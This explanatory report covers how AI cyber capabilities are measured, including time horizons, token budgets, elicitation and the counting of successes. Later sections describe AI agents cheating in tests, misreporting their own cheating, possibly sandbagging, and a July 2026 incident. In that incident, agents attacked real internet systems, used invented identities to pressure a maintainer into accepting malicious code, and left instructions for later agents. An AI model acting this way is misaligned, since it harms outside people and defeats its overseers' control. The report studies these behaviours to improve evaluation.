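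Human time gives less detail than a step score about what the agent did and where it got stuck. It also gives very different tasks the same value if they take people equally long. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Still, expert time seems to partly track how difficult tasks are for agents. Across 78 cyber tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to expert time, with a lot of variation.

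The human times can be wrong too. An early estimate of cyber horizons, later reviewed in *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), put the best models at only 6 minutes for 50% success. It gave models one attempt at each task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times. Some of the times came from competitions, where the recorded time was the fastest team's. A typical expert would take longer, so these times make tasks look shorter than they are and lower the estimated horizon. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why the cyber horizons were so far below METR's for software.

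### Doubling times

AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months at both the 50% and 80% levels. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the 80% level. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the slower rate and about 5.9 at the faster one.

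Part of the acceleration AISI describes may come from the choice of starting date. The 4.7-month figure covers models since late 2024, which is when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in text before they answer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* traces its 8-month trend back to early 2023 and calls 8 months an upper bound. A study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

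The evidence for rapid growth since late 2024 is fairly good. AISI's estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, and the early estimate that Peters reviewed was about 5 months for cyber. Unsurprisingly, these studies agree better on the rate of growth than on the horizons themselves. If a study underestimates every human time by half, its horizons are also half as long as they should be, but its doubling time is unchanged.

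Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and by then its suite could barely measure these models.

### Running out of hard tasks

Evaluators can estimate a time horizon only if the model sometimes fails, because the failures determine where the logistic curve falls. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview got a perfect score on them despite the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

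If a model succeeds at everything up to 12 hours, its results are about equally compatible with an 80% horizon of 15 hours, 50 hours or 500 hours. AISI measures the uncertainty by resampling its tasks and attempts 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. The upper limits for these two models were very high. More attempts at the same six tasks would mostly have added more successes, so finding where the models' reliability begins to fall would require harder tasks.

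With only six long tasks, the estimates are also sensitive to which ones AISI chose, because six others might have been harder or easier for AI models. AISI had few human times for these tasks too, so it knew least about the top of the scale.

AISI limited the models with a token cap and a simple scaffold, which caused enough failures that it could still calculate a horizon and compare new models with old ones. In May it reported that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The capped figures are useful for comparisons, but they understate what the best models can do. AISI later estimated the frontier horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Fourteen hours is longer than any task in the suite AISI described in May, so that estimate probably depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

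METR had the same problem with a larger suite. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more as a suite runs out of hard tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the example of a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier ones. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), again described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

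Ranges delayed saturation, but not for long. AISI reported the first full solve of The Last Ones in April and the perfect scores on Zero Energy in December. When models solve a range every time, evaluators can still compare how long they take. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was just over a third of its predecessor's, even though the two models had the same full-solve rate.

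## Getting the model to do its best

A model's success rate depends partly on its set-up, most of which the evaluator chooses. A model that solves a range in 2 of 10 attempts might do better with a larger token budget, or fail every time with its safeguards switched on. Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability in a test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the computation used to train a model.

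### What the evaluator sets

A token budget usually covers everything the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so a large budget runs out sooner than one might expect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) estimates that 250 turns on one software benchmark used up to 16 million tokens, or about 64,000 per turn. At that rate, 100 million tokens would last roughly 1,600 turns.

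A long attempt also outgrows the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. The smallest window among the models in that paper's main experiment was 200,000 tokens. Once the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model summarize the earlier turns and replaced them with the summary, a method called compaction. Without some such method, an agent can't make good use of tens of millions of tokens. But a summary can omit a detail that matters only hours later, so the way a scaffold shortens the history may also affect the score.

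Other parts of the scaffold matter as well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, cites published results in which GPT-4o scored 23.2% on a set of software tasks in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. The survey also found that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can come close to an elaborate one. A model can also look weak only because engineers spent less time tuning its scaffold. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon work and put less effort into the rest.

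The evaluator also writes the instructions and chooses the agent's tools. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. It tightened the controls after agents used that access to act against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. The change was necessary, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, since a lower score under the new rules may reflect the loss of a useful tool rather than a less capable agent.

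NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, covers two less visible settings. One is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons in text before it acts. The other is the provider that runs the model, which matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities on different providers. The guidance does not cover agent tests, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

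### Safeguards and checkpoints

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some add monitoring that blocks such requests. Evaluators often test versions without these protections. NIST explains that in the assessment of Kimi K3, testers disabled the system-level safeguards on closed American models, which are on in the public versions. AISI did the same when it tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy, and warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment.

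These warnings matter because safeguards can differ greatly between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get around its cyber safeguards, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A model that does better on a range with safeguards off may therefore be less useful than a weaker model to an attacker using the public service. But multiplying a range score by these percentages would not show how a model performs with safeguards on, because an attempt involves many requests, most of which may look harmless, and a person can rephrase a refused request.

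Outside testers have wanted to measure both conditions for some time. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists the ability to turn safeguards on and off among the kinds of access they need. A test with safeguards off shows what the model could do if the protections failed, while a test with them on shows what the protected product allows. The test with safeguards off is more relevant for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards after its release, and that the developer cannot recall it.

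The choice of checkpoint needs the same care. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one succeeded in 6 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the newer checkpoint also went to Anthropic's partners, so anyone judging what those partners could do with the model needed the newer result.

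### How much a larger budget helps

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep token budgets small. Many models stopped making progress early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure, so extra tokens mostly added cost. In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular tested whether this still held. Each ran models released before November 2025 and models released that month on a subset of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction.

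Success rates rose with the token budget for older and newer models, and the newer ones kept improving up to larger budgets. They could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

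AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula, the success rate *S* at a budget of *B* tokens is roughly

*S*(*B*) = *a* + *b* log₂ *B*

where *b* is the gain per doubling and *a* sets the overall level. AISI illustrates what is at stake with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the same model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. The formula can hold only over a limited stretch, since no success rate can pass 100%.

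The smooth rise comes from averaging over many tasks that need different minimum amounts of work. A range is one long task, and its success rate can stay at zero for most of the budget. No model that AISI had tested by July 2026 could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so even the best of them would have scored 0 in 10 with a cap of 10 million. An evaluator who sees 2 in 10 on a range therefore can't use the gain per doubling from a suite of puzzles to predict the success rate with a larger budget.

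The longer attempts were still fairly cheap. At AISI's limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always under $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

Irregular proposed judging whether an attack is economically feasible by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts at The Last Ones cost $85 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $425. With very small token budgets, the cost per success is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

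Minimising the cost per success is a sensible way to save money, but it can miss part of what a model can do. Suppose two in ten attempts succeed with a smaller budget of $40 each, and three in ten succeed with a larger budget of $85 each. Each success then costs $200 with the smaller budget and about $283 with the larger one. An evaluator minimising that cost would choose the smaller budget and measure a success rate of 2 in 10, but an attacker who badly wanted the target would pay for the larger one.

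Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Task size clearly contributes to the cost of The Last Ones. If an expert charged $100 an hour, 20 hours of work would cost $2,000, several times the cost per success in the example above.

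AISI warns that its curves could shift with more data because the samples are small. It also couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the scaffold rather than the model. The best evidence that the model matters is the comparison between older and newer models in the same type of scaffold.

### Why newer models gain more

In a June 2026 paper, McFadyen and colleagues studied the question beyond cyber security, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The cyber results came from data AISI had already collected on ten models attempting 71 CTFs, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and five models attempting The Last Ones, with caps of up to 100 million. Each model made ten attempts at each task on the five main benchmarks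 and five at each cyber task.

To let the model do more work, the main experiment raised the token budget, used compaction to shorten the history, and let the model submit another answer within the same attempt, up to 999 times. An attempt ended if the model repeated essentially the same answer three times in a row. After each answer, the model received feedback on whether it was correct in half the attempts and only an acknowledgement in the other half.

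The benefit of a larger budget varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
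| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains also varied a lot between models, and FrontierMath contributed only 12 tasks. Tokens still matter on the software benchmarks, despite the small gains there. Typical budgets for those tests are already large, and AISI's summary of the work reports a rise of about 25% on them between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had stopped improving within the usual small budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most where a model can test its work, revise it and keep searching. A cyber range offers many such opportunities because the model can see whether each command worked.

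On the cyber CTFs, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still completing more steps near the end of their budgets. The other two levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

To find out why newer models do better with large budgets, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Reach increased with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reliability increased on all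 except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on only four.

So newer models gain more mainly because they can solve harder tasks in a long attempt, and do so more consistently. On the cyber CTFs, all three measures improved, and the gains in reach and reliability were greatest on the harder tasks. But AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

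The cyber results are somewhat less certain than the rest because they come from outside the controlled experiment. The whole paper also uses one kind of scaffold, which McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept simple. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound, and a scaffold built for a given range might well improve the same model's performance.

### Tuning without inflating the score

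An evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the model succeeds can end up measuring the adjustments. For example, if the agent repeatedly stalls at step 18 and the evaluator adds a hint about that step, the next score will overstate what the agent could do on an unfamiliar network.

Luck can inflate a score even when the adjustments do nothing. Suppose an evaluator tries ten versions of the instructions, with ten attempts for each, and the true success rate is 20% under all of them. The best version then has about a 72% chance of showing at least 4 successes in 10. If it does, and the evaluator reports only that version, the model's success rate will look at least twice as high as it is. Scoring the chosen version on fresh attempts would remove this error.

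AISI's protocol is a checklist meant to make elicitation more disciplined. Before the main experiment, evaluators should establish an appropriate baseline to compare new prompts or scaffolds against, specify the type of analysis so that it is harder to pick a flattering one later, and run a small pilot study. Researchers then report negative results as well as positive ones, which saves colleagues from repeating failed ideas and shows how many versions the researchers tried before one worked.

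Under the protocol, evaluators should look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could help. If an agent fails because it keeps formatting its commands wrongly, the evaluator learns little about its ability to attack a network, and an attacker would soon correct the problem.

The protocol calls for avoiding data leakage, which here means letting information from the test tasks influence the set-up. NAAIMES gives a procedure for this and refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail. Evaluators divide their tasks into three sets with no overlap. They explore freely on two to five tasks, tune the set-up on a larger set, and keep the last set for the final score, without looking at it during tuning. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It also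 calls for recording every change, the reason for it and its effect.

Setting some tasks aside as an unseen test works well for a suite of 71 CTFs but not for a range, which is a single task. All ten attempts at The Last Ones are attempts at the same problem. An evaluator could instead tune the scaffold on puzzles and other ranges, then freeze it before starting the ten attempts that count. The scaffold might suit the new range less well than one tuned for it, which would lower the score, but that is probably better than a score nobody can interpret. The evaluator can also run another batch with a scaffold tuned for the range and report that result separately.

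### Comparing models or finding the maximum

An evaluator who wants to track progress needs to keep the set-up the same. If last year's model had 10 million tokens and this year's has 100 million, the change in score combines the effects of a different model and a bigger budget. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve should instead use whatever budget, scaffold and instructions suit the model best. NAAIMES resolves part of this conflict by separating grading from how a model produces its work. Grading should be the same for every model. How far to standardise the rest depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model badly is a poor measure of what that model could do.

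AISI used both approaches in its April 2026 results for Mythos Preview. It kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens on the easier CTFs, as it had for models going back to 2022, and gave every model 50 million on the harder ones. The chart for the easier CTFs allows comparison over several years, and the chart for the harder ones shows more of what recent models can do.

Testing every model at the same small token budget can understate progress. For models released over the year to July 2026, AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time more than a third shorter. The smaller budget cuts off newer models where they have improved most. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range.

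The same ten attempts can measure the success rate at both a generous token budget and smaller ones. The evaluator runs them with the generous budget and records how many tokens each successful attempt used. The success rate at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within it. If the two solves in a 2 in 10 result took 45 million and 90 million tokens, the result at 50 million is 1 in 10. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with the smaller budget, which may be untrue if it knows its budget and paces itself. Changes to the scaffold or the safeguards still require new attempts.

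If a model scores 2 in 10 with a standard scaffold and 40 million tokens, the evaluator can compare it with earlier models tested with the same set-up. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports a comparison of this kind by AISI on a newer range called Doing Life, where Claude Mythos 5 scored 2 in 10 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3 in 10. AISI rightly called their performance comparable, since the counts are so close. But a modest set-up gives little idea of the most an attacker could get out of a model. In the first example, the token budget or the scaffold may have caused some of the eight failures.

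If the 2 in 10 comes from a carefully tuned scaffold, a very large budget and a version without safeguards, the eight failures are less likely to be due to the set-up, so the result is better evidence about the model's limits. An older model's 0 in 10 from the standard set-up is not a fair comparison, though, because the difference could come from the set-up rather than the newer model. The result may also exaggerate what most attackers could do. AISI notes that attackers differ in elicitation skill, expertise and access to computing power, and few could match a government institute that has spent weeks on a scaffold.

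When deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, evaluators should give more weight to the generous set-up, because judging a dangerous model safe is the worse mistake. The modest set-up is better for describing a trend.

### When the curve is still rising

If a model's success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on its capability. McFadyen and colleagues put a number on the climb by comparing the score *y* at the cap with the score at half the cap:

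*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

This gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, at the rate seen over the last doubling. They call the remaining growth weak when *g* is below 1.

Ten attempts at a range are too few for this measure to work on full solves, because a single attempt can change the result. If both successes in a 2 in 10 result came in the first half of the budget, *g* is 0 and the curve looks flat, but if one came in the second half, *g* is about 33 and the curve looks very steep. Steps are more informative, and McFadyen and colleagues used them rather than full solves for The Last Ones. If most of the eight failed attempts were still completing new steps in their last 20 million tokens, a larger budget would probably produce more solves. If all eight had been stuck since the halfway point, more tokens alone would probably not help, although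 a better scaffold might.

A sound report would say that the model fully solved the range in 2 of 10 attempts within 100 million tokens, that several failed attempts were still making progress when they ran out of tokens, and that the rate would probably be higher with a larger budget. It would also name the checkpoint and scaffold and state whether the safeguards were on. Reporting the result as "at least 20%" would be wrong, even if the success rate is still rising with the budget, because the observed rate can be above or below the true rate. The true rate at that budget might be 10%, with two lucky successes, and a larger budget might raise it only to 15%.

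Many published results don't even state the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks they studied, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, and 42 gave no token limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of compute-heavy runs from attempts that use less compute. Until those forecasts prove reliable, evaluators can only find out what a model would do with twice the budget by running it with that budget.

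## Checking successes and deciding which runs count

Both numbers in a result of 2 in 10 depend on the evaluator's decisions. One of the two successes may have come from a shortcut that the rules forbade. With only ten attempts, counting that run as a failure would halve the success rate. Some of the eight failures may have come from a broken machine or a refusal, in which case they are poor evidence about the agent's skill.

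### Four rates from the same ten attempts

Suppose reviewers find that in one of the two solves, the agent took the answer from a file the builders had left behind by mistake. Suppose they also find that in two of the failures, a machine on the only route to the objective never started. The same ten attempts then support four different results.

| Corrections made | Result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
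| None | 2 in 10 | 20% |
| Strike out the shortcut | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Leave out the two broken runs | 2 in 8 | 25% |
| Both | 1 in 8 | 12.5% |

The highest rate is two and a half times the lowest, even though nobody has changed the model or run another attempt. If an official had set the danger threshold at 10%, as in Gekker and colleagues' example, the lowest rate would only just reach it.

If an agent succeeds only by using a forbidden shortcut, the attempt stays in the total as a failure, because the agent had a fair chance to solve the range and didn't. An attempt should be left out of the total if a machine never started, since the agent had no such chance. If two of ten attempts are dropped for this reason and time allows, running two more is better than reporting 2 in 8.

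Evaluators need to check successes for faults as carefully as failures. Suppose a fault affected four of the ten attempts, three failures and one success. Excluding all four leaves 1 success in 6, or 17%. An evaluator who investigated only the failures would exclude three attempts and report 2 in 7, or 29%. If the agent itself crashes the machine it is attacking, the attempt should still count as a failure, because a real attacker would have had the same problem.

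Interruptions can bias the success rate even if they happen at random. Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones because they run until the budget is gone instead of ending when the agent reaches the objective. If failures last twice as long, a random outage is about twice as likely to interrupt an attempt that would have failed as one that would have succeeded. Dropping every interrupted attempt then removes a larger share of failures than of successes, which raises the measured rate. The bias was probably negligible for GPT-6 Astra's one interrupted attempt on Zero Energy, since the other eleven all succeeded.

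How to count refusals depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If three of the eight failures were refusals, the agent succeeded in 2 of the 7 attempts it did not refuse, or 29%. That is closer to what a test with safeguards off would measure, but only if the refused attempts would have gone much like the others. They might not have, because a model may be more likely to refuse once it has got far enough for the attack to look serious. It is best to report both 20% and 29%.

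### Shortcuts that look like solves

In July 2026, AISI examined forbidden shortcuts in its own cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut or workaround that the task was not meant to permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Scope matters a great deal in a hacking test because the agent is supposed to attack the machines inside the range, but not the computer it runs on or the software that scores it.

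AISI used a language model as a monitor. It read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and actions, and labelled both whole attempts and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it would miss. Because the monitor can miss some cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

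Every model in the study tried to cheat in some of its attempts without being prompted to. The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable, and AISI concludes that it depends heavily on how developers train each model. The common forms were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Models often tried several of these, sometimes within one attempt.

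These are rates of attempted cheating, so a reader can't subtract them from a success rate. An agent may try a forbidden shortcut, fail, and then solve the task properly, or it may cheat and still not solve the task. For the capability results it publishes, AISI also has staff review transcripts by hand, and it says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results. However, a shortcut that both the monitor and the reviewers missed would be counted as a genuine solve. Undetected cheating can only add false successes, so a checked result of 2 in 10 means that at most two runs were genuine solves, assuming reviewers did not reject a legitimate one.

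Asking a model whether it cheated is not a good substitute for checking. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models that named the action often described it as allowed, and AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

The model's written reasoning was not a much better guide to whether it had cheated. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it sets how much it writes before each step. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. Reviewers therefore have to start from what the agent did.

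### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators count runs with cheating can change the result far more than it does in the 2 in 10 example. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules for handling cheating.

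| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Range at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of this model. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this review was for confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

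The suite has so few long tasks that counting cheating as success on a handful of them moves the fitted curve far to the right, beyond the range in which METR trusts the suite. Discarding the cheated runs left METR with no data on several of the tasks that would have been most informative.

The same rules have a smaller effect on a single range. If one of the two solves in a 2 in 10 result was a cheat, the rate is 10% when the evaluator counts it as a failure, 11% (1 in 9) when they discard it, and 20% when they count it as a success. Discarding distorts the rate more when cheating is common. Suppose an agent solves the range honestly twice, fails honestly three times, and cheats in the other five attempts. Discarding those five gives 2 in 5, or 40%. If the agent cheated because it was stuck, most of the five would otherwise have failed, so 40% is far too high.

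Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do. An agent that finds an easy shortcut has less reason to look for the harder route, which it might have found without the shortcut. METR's usual rule still seems the best default, because the model gets credit only for what it has shown it can do. But a low score under this rule is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if many of the failures were successes discounted for cheating. Removing the shortcut and running new attempts would measure the model's ability better than any way of counting the old ones.

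### Setting the rules in advance

An evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the results can easily choose the ones that give the more welcome answer. A developer that hopes to release a model would rather see 1 in 10, and a testing company that wants attention for its findings might prefer 2 in 8. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to examine a surprising result more closely than an expected one, and in ten long attempts at a complicated network they will usually find something wrong with at least one.

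Before the first attempt, evaluators should write down what counts as a full solve, which actions disqualify one, which faults make an attempt invalid, and how they will treat refusals and interruptions. They should also decide whether to replace invalid attempts. A reviewer can judge some faults from the machines' own logs without knowing whether the agent succeeded, so the outcome is less likely to sway the decision. Evaluators should publish the number of attempts started, the number counted, and the reason for each exclusion.

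Written rules won't cover every case. For instance, a rule that counts only solves using the path the builders planted would exclude a solve through a real flaw they didn't know about. The evaluator can then report the result with and without the disputed run and explain why it is disputed.

The agent's instructions also need to state the rules. METR thinks the wording of the instructions and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat. If the instructions don't list a system as out of bounds, it's harder to call an attack on it cheating, and two evaluators could reasonably score the same attempt differently.

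### Why an attempt failed

A transcript records what the agent wrote during an attempt, which commands it ran and what they returned. Reviewers use it to find out why an attempt failed. When the agent lacks the ability, the commands usually run as they should, but the agent misreads the output, keeps repeating an approach that doesn't work, or never finds the right one. A refusal is usually easy to see, because either the model declines to go on or the provider's filter returns an error. When the environment is faulty, reasonable commands tend to fail in the same way across several attempts. If the builders' own solution now fails at that point too, the fault is in the range.

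Ten attempts of about 1,600 turns each, roughly what 100 million tokens might allow, leave evaluators with about 16,000 turns to read. AISI has published two tools to help. One, Transect, helps evaluators follow what an agent did, decide which parts to investigate, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Automated searches can miss important cases. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for signs that Claude had reached the real internet, and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with simple signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. This wider search found no further incidents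 of similar severity.

People also miss things. In its reviews of training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Evaluators should therefore keep their transcripts after publishing a result and be ready to correct the count. For example, an attempt in a supposedly offline range that turns out to have had internet access was a different test from the others.

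Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the hardest cause to establish. An agent that finds a password and never uses it may be holding back, or it may have forgotten the password when the scaffold shortened its history. The transcript alone often doesn't show which happened. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators try to tell which models are hiding something.

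Anthropic's own investigation is a good reason not to take a model's explanation at face value. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this written reasoning did not justify such strong claims. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, varying the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence barely changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

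A model can also fail because it stops deliberately. In one of the incidents, an internal Anthropic model ended its attack partway through after identifying the target as a real system, although it continued in most reruns. A scoring program would record the stopped attempt as a failure. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. It seems wise to give agents a way to end an attempt, and to count the attempts they end separately from other failures.

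### The July 2026 incident at AISI

Evaluators want agents to be persistent and inventive, and such agents may look for a way forward outside the range. This happened at AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026, during the comparison of two ranges whose instructions were sometimes wrong. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 attempts (21%), for a total of 17 actions. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 attempts.

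In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that several cases narrowly avoided harm and that this depended on people being vigilant. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

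AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI (2026). It had not told them how they could use the internet. AISI's security staff noticed the activity through general monitoring of data leaving its systems and contained it within about an hour of discovery. Nobody had set up monitoring that could stop an agent during an attempt.

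In the incident, some agents also used material that other agents had left behind. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Each attempt should start fresh, but resetting the range does not remove what an earlier agent left on the internet. If the ninth attempt succeeds with help from the fourth, a result of 2 in 10 no longer describes ten independent attempts.

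### The pause and the new controls

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation activity after tightening controls on internet access, starting to monitor evaluations while they run, and reassessing how it designs the tests and their environments. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain agents. All four incidents it found involved the same testing partner. Claude could reach the open internet from that partner's environments, even though the instructions said it had no access. Anthropic now asks testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep agents offline by default and to verify this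 before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, because descriptions may turn out to be false.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

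Better-behaved models would help, but evaluators can't yet rely on them. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

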